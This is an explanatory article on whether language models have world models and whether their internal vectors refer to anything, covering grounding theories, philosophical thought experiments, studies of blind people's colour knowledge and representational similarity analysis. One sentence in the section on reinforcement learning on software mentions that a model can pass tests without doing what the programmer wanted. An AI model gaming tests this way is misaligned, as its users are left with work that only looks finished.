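# World models built from human concepts and the grounding problem of language models

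## What language models learn, and what a world model is

A large language model is a neural network that estimates what is likely to come next in a text. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing and use them to run chatbots such as ChatGPT. A world model is a representation of the state of some environment, together with a rule for how that state changes, including in response to actions. Researchers disagree about whether training on text alone can produce a world model, and about whether anything inside a language model refers to the world that the text describes. Some want to base AI systems instead on video and robot experience, on programs that describe objects and causes, or on internal spaces laid out to match the concepts people use.

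In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell quotes opposing views on what a model can learn from text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that text is "a projection of the world", so a network that predicts text well enough must learn a compressed, usable representation of that world. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and the philosopher Jacob Browning argue that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. A 2022 survey asked language-processing researchers whether a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense, and their answers split almost evenly. Some of the disagreement is about terminology. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) recall heated conversations in which nobody could tell what the dispute was about.

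### Tokens, embeddings and latent space

Before a language model processes a sentence, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each its number in a fixed vocabulary. "Fragile" may be a single token in one vocabulary and two tokens, "frag" and "ile", in another. For each token in the vocabulary, the network stores a vector, or list of numbers, called the token's embedding. A vector can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. The network passes the embeddings through many layers of arithmetic, which carry information from earlier words into the vectors of later ones. The vector for "glass" therefore ends up different in "he drank from the glass" and "a window of coloured glass", though both began as the same embedding.

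Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters $\theta$, so that the network gives a high probability to the token that really comes next. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose the text is "careful, that cup is fragile". If the network gives "fragile" a probability of 0.5 at the last step, that step adds 0.69 to the sum (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.61. Training repeats this comparison over enormous numbers of tokens and adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss. The formula has no term for cups or truth. If a network comes to encode that porcelain breaks, it does so because this makes text about porcelain easier to predict. Developers afterwards train chatbots further, for instance on people's ratings of their answers,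 and many current models also take in images, so "trained on text alone" describes a stage of training better than it describes most finished products.

A network's latent space is the space of its internal vectors. It has many dimensions; *LLMs and Beyond* gives the example of Meta's Llama models, whose vectors have 4,096 entries. The name can mislead, because statisticians call a variable latent when it stands for a quantity they cannot measure directly. *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) notes that the meaning has since drifted. The vectors inside generative models do not correspond to any known hidden physical quantity. They hold perceptually meaningful information in compact form, and in many cases they are a fixed function of the input. Saying that a system has a latent space means only that it has internal vectors, and doesn't specify what those vectors are about.

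### Cup, glass and rock

An older and simpler method than next-token training shows why words end up near one another: count their neighbours. Take a small collection of sentences and count how often "drink", "broke" and "threw" occur within a few words of "cup", "glass" and "rock". With invented counts:

| Word | near "drink" | near "broke" | near "threw" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| glass | 6 | 6 | 1 |
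| rock | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Each row is a vector with three entries. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which for counts like these runs from 0, when the words share no neighbours, to 1, when they have the same neighbours in the same proportions. For "cup" and "glass" it is $(8 \times 6 + 3 \times 6 + 1 \times 1) / (\sqrt{74} \times \sqrt{73})$, or 0.91. "Glass" and "rock" come to 0.33, and "cup" and "rock" to 0.22.

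The high figure for "cup" and "glass" means that people use the two words in similar contexts. They do so largely because they use cups and glasses for similar things, so the table indirectly carries information about the world, but it also loses a lot. A cosine of 0.91 doesn't show whether cups and glasses are alike in use, shape or material. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" also appear in very similar contexts, so their vectors are often close together. The column for "broke" combines "the glass broke" with "the rock broke the window", so the counts don't distinguish the thing that breaks from the thing that breaks it, a distinction that someone handling a cup needs. The table also doesn't connect the row labelled "cup" to any actual cup.

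With more text, counts of this sort become informative. Word2vec and GloVe, two widely used methods for making word embeddings, produce spaces in which one direction tracks gender and another tracks the relation between a country and its capital. Li and colleagues point out that the raw co-occurrence counts already contain these relations in roughly linear form. The GloVe report includes simple projections of the counts as a baseline, and they perform nearly as well as the finished model. A researcher who finds geography in a network's vectors may therefore have found a property of the training text that the network needed little computation to capture. Language models have more to work with than a table of counts, because they process words in order. The vector for "glass" in "the rock broke the glass" can in principle encode that the glass is now in pieces, but whether it does has to be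 tested by experiment.

### Concepts

A concept is the mental representation a person uses to identify a kind of thing, a property or an event and to reason about it. Someone with the concept of a cup can recognise one, say what it is for, and expect the coffee to spill when it tips over. Concepts belong to a wider human conceptual structure, which is the way people divide the world into kinds, properties, objects, causes and agents, together with the similarities among these. Psychologists measure parts of this structure by asking many people to rate words. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, for example, Xu, Peng and colleagues use ratings from 829 people in one collection and 3,500 in another to place about 4,442 concepts on scales. Some of the scales concern the senses, some concern bodily action, and some concern neither.

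Psychology has several accounts of what a concept is. According to prototype theory, which Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s, people sort things by their likeness to a typical example, so categories have graded edges. When William Labov showed people drawings of wider and wider vessels, their answers shifted gradually from "cup" to "bowl". The theory view holds that concepts are embedded in explanations. Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had altered to look like a skunk, and the older children said it was still a raccoon, because they thought its kind depended on something deeper than looks. Elizabeth Spelke and other infant researchers argue for core knowledge, a small set of early expectations about objects, agents, number and space on which later concepts build. Lawrence Barsalou argues that concepts involve perceptual simulation, so that thinking of a cup is partly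 re-enacting seeing, gripping and drinking from one. These accounts can all be partly right, but they set different standards for a machine. Likeness to a typical cup is easy to represent as distance between vectors. The theory view would also require the machine to represent explanations, such as why porcelain breaks, which are not distances, and perceptual simulation would require a hand to have gripped the cup.

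### World models

The phrase "world model" has a stable core and loose edges. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works that has not yet gone through peer review, put the core this way: given a current state and an action, the model predicts the next state. In symbols, it consists of a latent state $s$ and a transition model

$$p(s' \mid s, a)$$

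the probability that the environment will be in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Let $s$ be "a whole glass cup, held a metre above a stone floor" and $a$ be "let go". A reasonable transition model might give the state "broken cup on the floor" a probability of 0.8, and for the same cup in plastic a probability of 0.02. To look further ahead, the system feeds each predicted state back in with the next action, which gives an imagined sequence of events, or rollout.

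This definition excludes static representations and purely generative decoders. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) distinguishes both from a latent world model. A static representation encodes meaning without modelling change, and a purely generative decoder produces plausible output without keeping a stable internal state. The table for cup, glass and rock is a static representation because it cannot take an action as input or represent the state that follows.

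In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions, and tries out alternatives on it. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave the idea its best-known neural-network form. Craik held that a model must have a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. This means that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the moment, though it need not look like the process. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like a tide but combines oscillations so that its output follows the water level at a given place. A person had to set the machine for that place and read the result as a depth of water. Craik counted both translations, into the model and back out, as parts of thought, along with the reasoning in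 between.

Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing experiment measured how much prediction adds to a description of the current scene. One network compressed each video frame into a vector of 32 numbers. A second learned to predict the next vector from the current one, the action and its own memory. A small controller, with 867 parameters, then steered the car. When the controller received only the compressed frame, it averaged 632 points over 100 random tracks, with a spread of 251, and the car wobbled off the sharper corners. When it also received the predictive network's memory, it averaged 906, with a spread of 21, passing the 900 points needed to solve the task. The memory helped because training had already shaped it to carry information about what comes next; the controller did not simulate possible futures and choose among them. In a second experiment, using a video game in which the player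 dodges fireballs, they trained the controller entirely inside the predictive network's imitation of the game and then transferred it to the real one.

### A model inside a network and a world on a screen

Research communities use the term "world model" differently. According to Chu and colleagues, reinforcement-learning researchers, who train agents by reward, judge a world model by whether it improves the agent's performance, while a computer-vision researcher may judge it by how good the generated frames look. A result that is strong by one of these standards can be irrelevant by the other.

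The debate about language models depends on whether a network contains a model, and Li and colleagues offer a test for this. Some simple function must lead from the network's internal vectors to a simplified state of the world. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner's control network might encode where the robot stands on a floor plan of the room. Good behaviour alone does not meet the test. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored table of move sequences, but they see little use in crediting it with a model of the game. They deliberately leave actions aside, so their criterion covers the state $s$ and not the transition rule. Mitchell, following Jacob Andreas of MIT, arranges such internal models by the questions people can answer with them. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also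 gives their positions tomorrow. Only a simulator can work out what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier. She puts word spaces built from co-occurrence in the same class as maps.

Outside research papers, "world model" now often means a generated environment that a user can explore. Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. According to NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026), it builds a scene frame by frame while the user moves through it with the keyboard. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* reports that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from World Labs, the company founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, classes the preceding version, Genie 3, as a renderer, meaning a system that outputs what a viewer would see, with no explicit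 three-dimensional structure behind it. Such a network may or may not contain an internal model of the place it displays, and Li and colleagues make the same point about the first Genie. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes that a system can infer a compact state that supports good decisions and still draw poor pictures, while a realistic video generator may lose track of hidden objects and causes and so be unreliable for control.

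### Three questions about a fragile cup

Someone at a table says, "Pass me the cup, but be careful, it is fragile." Asking whether a machine understands this request means asking at least three questions.

One question is whether the machine's representations have the same structure as human concepts. A person who hears the sentence groups the cup with other vessels, takes "fragile" to describe the cup rather than the passing, and connects fragility with material, force and breakage. A machine matches this structure to the extent that its internal states preserve those groupings and connections. Researchers can test this without a physical cup by comparing which things the machine represents as similar with which things people consider similar.

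Reference is the connection between a concept and the thing it picks out, such as between "the cup" and a particular cup on a table. A machine could have every relation among concepts right and still lack this connection. *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022) illustrates this with compass directions. A model can learn from text that north and south are opposites, but its training gives it no access to the direction a person should walk when told to go north. The paper grants that the relations learned from text could be identical to those a grounded model would learn, so getting them all right would not show whether the model's concepts refer to anything in the world. Grounding is whatever supplies the connection. Philosophers and cognitive scientists dispute whether it requires perception and bodily action.

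Prediction and planning depend on the transition model. Suppose a robot can see that a cup is transparent and puts the probability that it is glass rather than plastic at 0.7. With the probabilities given earlier, the cup would break if dropped with probability $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.02$, or about 0.57. The word "fragile" is evidence about the hidden material. If it raises the probability of glass to 0.95, the probability that a dropped cup breaks rises to 0.76. If the robot would drop the cup three times in ten when tossing it across the table, and once in a hundred when handing it over slowly, the risk of a broken cup is about 0.23 for the toss and under 0.01 for the hand-over, so the robot should hand it over. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built a system that works this way in *Language Grounding Through Neuro-Symbolic Interaction in a 3D World*. Its dynamics model learns through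 interaction that glass cups break when thrown and plastic ones do not, and a separate language model then uses the dynamics model.

The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. In *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, Barker and Leonetti start from agents that plan successfully in latent states people cannot interpret, and they had to build a translator to find out what the plans meant. Such an agent has a useful model with no evident likeness to human concepts. A barcode on a crate of cups refers to that crate and no other, but it has no conceptual structure and cannot be used to predict what happens if the crate falls.

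## The argument that text-trained representations are ungrounded

Critics of language models press hardest on reference. They can accept that a network places "cup" near "glass", and even that it answers questions about breakage correctly, and still deny that anything inside it is about cups. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training gives a language model access only to the form of language, that is, to which tokens occur and in what order.
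2. Form alone does not fix what words refer to.
3. Therefore the model's internal states refer to nothing.

Critics claim that when people read a model's output as being about cups, the readers supply all of the meaning. If ants wandering over sand happened to trace the words "the cup is fragile", a passer-by could read the sentence, but the tracks would not be about a cup. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) use such ant tracks as an example of marks that lack intrinsic meaning, the meaning that a state or an output has whether or not anyone interprets it.

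As stated, the argument has a gap. The second premise is that form does not fix reference, but the conclusion follows only if nothing else fixes it either. A stranger on a train who overhears the name "Ottilie" can ask who Ottilie is, and the question is about a particular woman even though the stranger has only heard her name. Philosophers who think that models' words refer often point to this gap rather than dispute either premise.

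### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out the older version of the problem in 1990, for programs that manipulate symbols by rule. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The same difficulty arises with an English dictionary, which might define "cup" as "a small vessel for drinking", "vessel" as "a hollow container", and "container" with still more words. If a finite dictionary defines every word it uses, a reader who keeps looking up the words in each definition must eventually return to one they have already looked up. A reader who starts with no words therefore can't learn what any of them mean from the dictionary alone.

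Harnad's remedy was to connect some symbols to the senses through two kinds of representation. Iconic representations preserve the shape of what reaches the sense organs, and categorical representations keep only the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another. Someone who can already pick out horses and stripes this way can learn "zebra" from a definition.

The word "cup" is an arbitrary label, but the position of its vector depends on how people use the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the grounding problem still arises for vectors, because a vector's position relates it only to other vectors. They call this the vector grounding problem.

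Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it becomes very good at predicting how each islander will respond to the other, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail on questions about objects it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models now often answer such questions plausibly, so they retell the story with an octopus that the islanders may never detect. Its messages about coconuts still seem to have no meaning of their own, but the argument now rests entirely on that intuition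 about an imaginary animal, rather than on a prediction about performance.

The story also assumes that form can be fully separated from meaning, but in real languages form often reflects meaning. "I came, I saw, I conquered" gives the events in the order they happened. "If you drop it, it will break" puts the cause before the effect. Speakers also tend to put words for closely connected things close together. Text therefore carries much information about the world, but carrying information about something isn't enough to refer to it. Tree rings carry information about past droughts, yet few people would say that a tree refers to those droughts.

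### Five kinds of grounding

Some of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "grounding". Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five uses of it:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example for "cup" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and a thing or property in the world | the representation is about cups |
| Sensorimotor | a representation and others that come from the senses or from movement | the look of a cup, the grip on its handle |
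| Relational | a word and other words | a cup is a vessel |
| Communicative | two speakers' uses of a word | they settle which cup "the cup" means |
| Epistemic | a word and a store of facts | a database entry giving the cup's material |

They then ask which of these could give a system intrinsic meaning. Sensorimotor grounding, the remedy Harnad chose, ties the word "cup" to a mental image of a cup, which is another representation. If the image is about cups because it resembles them, then the resemblance connects the system to the world, and that claim needs defending. Two speakers who agree on how to use "cup" rely on meanings each of them already has, and a database entry needs a source for its own meaning. Relations among words are enough only for special cases such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences it allows. That leaves referential grounding. Cojocariu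 (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, considers the vector grounding problem unsolved but agrees that only this kind of grounding bears on it.

A developer therefore cannot solve the problem just by adding a camera or connecting a chatbot to a library of documents. Engineers often call such systems grounded, and they may be right in the sensorimotor or epistemic sense.

### Reassigning the points

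The second premise has better support than the octopus. Take three points $a$, $b$ and $c$ in a latent space, with the cosines that the invented counts gave for "cup", "glass" and "rock". Suppose that these numbers are everything there is to know about the points. Three points can stand for three things in six different ways, two of which are these:

| Pair of points | Cosine | Ordinary assignment | Reassigned |
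|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.91 | cup and glass | rock and cup |
| $b$ and $c$ | 0.33 | glass and rock | cup and glass |
| $a$ and $c$ | 0.22 | cup and rock | rock and glass |

In the last column, $a$ stands for the rock, $b$ for the cup and $c$ for the glass. Every cosine is the same as before, and nothing inside the network has changed.

The natural protest is that the reassignment is plainly wrong, because a rock and a cup are not very alike. This assumes that nearness in the space stands for likeness, and so far nothing has made it stand for likeness. Let $R(x, y)$ be how alike two things are, and let $\pi$ be the reassignment, which sends the cup to the rock, the glass to the cup and the rock to the glass. Now define a second relation:

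$$R^*(x, y) = R(\pi^{-1}(x), \pi^{-1}(y))$$

$R^*$ gives the rock and the cup the value that $R$ gives the cup and the glass. $R^*$ is contrived but definite, and the reassigned space matches it as well as the original space matches $R$. Some structures can be reassigned without a contrived relation. If "north" came to refer to east, "east" to south, and so on round the compass, words for opposite directions would still refer to opposite directions, and words for neighbouring directions to neighbouring ones.

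The mathematician Max Newman made essentially this objection to Bertrand Russell in 1928, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam later extended it to whole languages. The objection shows that if a model's states refer to cups rather than rocks, something besides the relations among those states must be responsible. It doesn't show that the states refer to nothing. Any theory that appeals to structure alone has to explain why one assignment of states to things is right when the structure is the same for all of them.

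### Whether structural similarity is enough

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, thinks that this objection does not apply to real language models. A network uses one fixed measure, cosine, and the relations in its space correspond to dimensions that people recognise, such as distance in time or the relation of a kind to its members. If only such relations count, $R^*$ is excluded and most reassignments fail. But Newman's question then applies to the restriction, because something has to make the recognisable relations the relevant ones. If they are relevant because people recognise them, the account again depends on a human interpreter.

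Søgaard's main evidence comes from translation. Researchers train one set of word vectors on English text and another on German, with no dictionary linking them, then look for a transformation that maps the English vectors onto the German ones. In one method, they train one network to transform the English vectors and a second to distinguish the results from real German vectors, until the second can no longer do so. Afterwards, the German vector nearest to the transformed vector for "dog" is often the one for "Hund". Søgaard argues that researchers could not extract dictionaries this way if models learned only syntax or the inferences that link words, so models must have learned something more.

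That conclusion is open to question, because English and German speakers live among the same dogs and cups and talk about them in similar patterns, so two systems that had learned only those patterns could still align. The method also connects words only to other words. Søgaard partly allows for this by distinguishing weak referential semantics, which relates words to some other representation of the world, from strong referential semantics, which relates them to the world itself. He claims to have evidence only for the weak kind.

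A better version of the structural view, which adds a condition from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, counts a correspondence between internal states and the world only if the system uses it and it directly explains why the system succeeds. Søgaard argues that language models meet this condition because they use differences between vectors to complete analogies, and because models whose spaces are structurally closer to those of other languages or to databases of facts tend to perform better. The philosopher Frances Egan objects to Shea that what counts as a direct explanation depends on what the explainer finds simple and convenient, and that convenience shouldn't determine what a state refers to. Søgaard thinks that structure naturally fixes the reference of some words, such as those for colours, and that causes outside the model fix the reference of others, such as people's names.

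### Selection for tracking facts

Coelho Mollo and Millière take their conditions for reference from theories that philosophers developed for brains. According to the peer-reviewed version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), a state refers to something in the world only if it carries information about that thing through a suitable causal connection and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

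The second condition is meant to explain error. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution preserved them because detecting edges was useful. An illusion called the Kanizsa triangle makes them respond where there is no edge. If the cells had no function, this response would not be a mistake, because they would just be cells that respond to edges and to some drawings. But their function is to detect edges, as a heart's function is to pump blood, so the response misrepresents the drawing.

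Language models meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium either. They learned the word from other people, and they still refer to uranium when they use it.

Function is harder to establish, because ordinary training selects for predicting tokens, and success at that is a fact about text. Their main argument therefore concerns the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In one method, direct preference optimisation, judges compare two answers to a prompt $x$. If $y_w$ is the answer they prefer and $y_l$ the one they reject, training minimises

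$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the new model may drift from the old one. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. This loss has no term for the world either, but facts about the world can affect it through the choice of the preferred answer, $y_w$. Suppose one answer says that a porcelain cup will probably break on a stone floor and the other says that it will bounce. If the judges prefer the first because porcelain does break, training strengthens the internal states that made that answer more likely. On this theory, those states then have the function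 of tracking breakage.

A weakness of this argument is that judges mark down what they believe to be false, so training also favours states that track the judges' beliefs. When those beliefs are true, the history of selection doesn't determine whether a state represents the fact or the belief. If they are false, training rewards tracking them anyway. Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid this problem in their illustration by supposing that judges rank answers only by truth. They also think general worries about whether content is determinate are misguided once theories of content are treated as scientific explanations. But here the two interpretations predict different behaviour whenever judges share a misconception, so the worry is not merely metaphysical.

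Søgaard also objects by imagining a language model that already answers so well that the extra training leaves every parameter unchanged. The files from before and after training are then identical, but on this position only the second refers to anything, because only it has the right history. If people copy both files across the internet, whether a given copy refers depends on which file it came from. Søgaard finds this absurd. Defenders of historical theories have long accepted results of this kind, since on their view a lump of tissue that formed by chance and matched a heart would not have the function of pumping blood. The result is harder to accept for software, which people copy constantly. Søgaard's description of the position as "chatbots only" is too narrow, because Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting tokens can be enough in restricted domains.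 For example, a network that learns to predict moves in a board game may come to track the position of the pieces because doing so improves its predictions.

Even if the argument succeeds in showing that language models refer, it does not show that they understand. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what the gain is if referential grounding is no evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a 2026 blog post that shares its title with their paper, repeat that a system can have states with content and yet have no mind. One reader of the post, Wojciech Kryszak, asks how a language model then differs from a PID controller, such as a device that holds an oven at a set temperature. Engineers choose the controller's settings, too, because those settings guide successful behaviour. Defenders of the theory probably have to grant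 that a simple controller can represent temperature in a thin sense. They can accept this, since the edge-detecting cells already refer to edges without understanding anything, but it makes reference a modest achievement.

### Words borrowed from a community

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen exploit the gap in the original argument. Søgaard places them among those who hold that a word refers through a chain of communication. A man is called James because someone gave him that name and other people picked it up. Later speakers refer to him through this chain, however little they know about him. Language models take their words from human writing, so their words may also belong to such chains. On this view, both premises of the original argument can be true while its conclusion is false.

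Søgaard mainly objects that the view is too permissive. A network that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same causal relation to its training text as a good chatbot trained on the same text. He also imagines two networks that both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One relies on the link between slamming and doors, and the other on an accidental link between Benny and doors. A theory based only on where the words came from treats the two networks alike. The finished network is also affected by the random numbers with which training begins, and these have no history of naming anything. Many tokens have no such history either. For example, nobody ever gave "frag" a referent, although English speakers have passed down "fragile" for centuries.

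Some of these cases concern understanding more than reference. A child who knows only that Socrates "was somebody Greek" understands very little about him but still refers to him. The capital-letter network is a better counterexample to the chain view, because it doesn't use words as names. A defender of that view therefore has to require some minimum of competent use, which makes what goes on inside the network relevant again.

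*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* holds that speakers' intentions fix the meanings of their words, and that language models lack intentions of the required kind. For example, "The glass is cracked" may be about a tumbler or a window pane, depending on what the speaker intends. This argument applies directly to a model's outputs, but it is less clear that it applies to internal states, since a cell in the visual cortex has no intentions either.

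In December 2025 Luciano Floridi and colleagues gave a more deflationary account, in which language models bypass the grounding problem by working with content that people have already grounded. The models ground none of it themselves. This would explain how an ungrounded system can be so useful. But it is hard to say how borrowing a meaning differs from having one, since most people also borrowed the meaning of "uranium" from others. A follower of Harnad could answer that these people can also recognise a cup when they see one, and that they learn borrowed words through words they have tied directly to experience, which a model trained on text alone does not have.

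### Language without reference

In his May 2026 essay *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, the cognitive scientist Barenholtz rejects altogether the demand that words refer to the world. He imagines archaeologists who find clay tablets in an unknown script and an algorithm that correctly predicts the right-hand side of each tablet from the left. People would still want to know what the symbols mean. He thinks language models have put human language in the same position, because they show that its words predict one another well enough to generate fluent speech without any contact with the world. He holds that language also works this way in people, and that the meaning of a sentence lies in what it produces, which may be more language, mental imagery or coordinated action.

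The success of language models supports part of this, since it shows that a system can continue a text fluently without direct access to what the text is about. But it doesn't show that the patterns would have existed if nobody had ever talked about anything. Phillip Hart, replying to the essay, argues that children first learn words from caregivers who use them for particular people and things, and pick up the patterns afterwards. Developers train their models on text that such speakers produced. Explaining coordinated action also seems to require reference. The request "Pass me the cup" succeeds when the listener passes the right cup, and it is hard to say which cup is right without saying which one the speaker meant.

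### What people born blind know about colour

Harnad's remedy raises the question of how much of a concept depends on sensing its object, which psychologists can test. John Locke wrote of a blind man who, after thinking hard about colours, concluded that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke's view suggests that a person born blind might memorise that marigolds are yellow but could not understand what colour is.

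Judy Kim and colleagues compared what blind and sighted people know about colour in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). People born blind were less likely than sighted people to give yellow as the colour of a banana or red as the colour of a stop sign, but the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars are, and they gave similar explanations of why things have their colours. They also made the same sorts of inference about invented objects, for which nobody could have told them the answer.

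An earlier study by Kim, Elli and Bedny, *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), compared what the two groups knew about how animals look. The groups agreed substantially about size, shape and skin texture, and disagreed most about colour, which sighted people found easiest to put into words. If blind people mainly remembered what others had told them, they should have known colour best. Their errors suggested that they instead inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was and where it lived.

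These results count against the claim that a concept of colour requires the sensation of colour, and they fit the idea that people can acquire a working theory of something through language. They are weaker evidence that language models can do the same, because a person born blind has touched fur and feathers, has handled bananas, and talks with people who point and hand things over. The studies show that someone can learn such concepts without one sense while having the others, but no study has tested, or could test, a person with no senses at all.

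### Images, robots and software

The first premise as worded is false for most leading models of 2026, because developers train them on images as well as text. But a critic can still make the argument by restating the premise with pixels in place of words. OpenAI trained its model CLIP to match pictures with captions by moving the vectors of true pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that CLIP connects words to pictures but has no evident function of representing the world beyond them. Their conclusion may be too strict. An internal state that responds to dogs in photographs helps CLIP choose the caption "a dog". If a board-game network represents the position of the pieces, it is not obvious why this state would not represent dogs.

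Robot bodies raise a similar issue. In SayCan, a Google system, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and separate robot skills carry them out. The language model's parameters did not depend on whether the apple arrived, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think the robot added nothing to what the model's states refer to. They contrast this with an agent that Felix Hill and colleagues trained in a simulated room in 2020. The agent looked at an unfamiliar object, received a sentence such as "This is a dax", and had to pick up the dax after the objects had changed places. It earned a reward only for picking up the right object. Selection therefore acted on the link between the word and the object, though only within the simulated world.

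Some newer systems extend this to real objects. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière single out models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn jointly from images, language, the robot's sense of its own position and records of its movements. Training preserves at least some of these models' internal states because they help the robot bring about a result. Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues go further and treat this kind of action as the basis of grounding.

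The objection about judges loses much of its force when language models are trained by reinforcement learning on software. Developers now let a model write a program, run it against a set of tests, and strengthen whatever led to a pass. Whether the tests pass doesn't depend on what any judge believes. If a state inside the model tracks whether a file exists, and training kept it because programs that open missing files crash, then the selection theory gives a fairly direct reason to say that the state is about the file. A version of the old worry remains, because training rewards passing the tests, and a program can pass them without doing what the programmer wanted. This kind of reference is also limited to things the computer can check, such as files, functions and numbers. A model's states about cups still depend on what people have written, photographed or approved.

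Many of these models now work inside larger systems, with external memory, search tools and programs that call the model repeatedly. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the model, a planning module, or the whole loop over time. They also suggest that the content may not match human concepts at all. Training keeps whatever helps with prediction or reward, whether or not people have a word for it. A state might track a feature common to programs that pass their tests, and refer to it as securely as any state refers to anything, even if no programmer has noticed it.

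## How closely latent spaces match human concepts

Researchers have found substantial agreement between the latent spaces of language models and human concepts. They test this by comparing how a model arranges words and objects with millions of human judgements collected by psychologists. The agreement is weaker for bodily action and for fine distinctions within a category, and it drops sharply when a model has to list the properties of a concept without guidance. These findings contradict the claim that a model's latent space has no connection with human concepts at all. Critics who hold that a model's internal states refer to nothing sometimes add this claim, which is easier to test than their claim about reference.

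Some studies compare people with a model's answers, and others compare them with its internal vectors. Only the vectors show the latent space directly. Companies keep the vectors of their leading models private, so much of the evidence about those models comes from their answers.

### Comparing two tables of distances

A model's vector for "cup" may have thousands of entries, while a person's ratings of the same word may fill six, so nobody can compare the two entry by entry. Representational similarity analysis compares the distances between things instead. Suppose a person and a model each rate four things from 0 to 5 for how strongly people experience them by touch and by taste (the numbers are invented):

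| | Person: touch, taste | Model: touch, taste |
|---|---|---|
| cup | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| glass | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| rock | 4, 0 | 5, 0 |
| soup | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |

The analyst first works out the distance between every two things, separately for the person and the model. For the person's cup and soup it is $\sqrt{(4-1)^2 + (3-5)^2}$, or 3.61. The analyst then ranks the six distances on each side from smallest to largest:

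| Pair | Person's distance | Rank | Model's distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup, glass | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| cup, rock | 3.00 | 3 | 4.47 | 5 |
| cup, soup | 3.61 | 5 | 1.41 | 2 |
| glass, rock | 3.16 | 4 | 3.61 | 4 |
| glass, soup | 2.83 | 2 | 2.24 | 3 |
| rock, soup | 5.83 | 6 | 5.83 | 6 |

The last step is to correlate the two columns of ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$ and there are $n$ pairs, Spearman's rank correlation is

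$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 14}{6 \times 35} = 0.6$$

A value of 1 means the person and the model put the pairs in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Here most of the disagreement comes from the cup and the soup, which the model places much closer together than the person does.

A high correlation doesn't show that a model represents concepts as a person does. A second model could give exactly the person's ratings but with touch and taste exchanged, so that a rock scores 0 for touch and 4 for taste. All six distances would stay the same, and the correlation with the person would be 1. This resembles the permutation argument, but exchanges scales instead of things. An analyst could detect the exchange by comparing the ratings scale by scale, but the entries of an internal vector have no labels, so this check isn't available for them.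 The correlation also depends on the choice of items. If half are animals and half are tools, any system that separates the two groups will score well, even if it arranges the animals badly. And the correlation doesn't show whether the network uses these distances.

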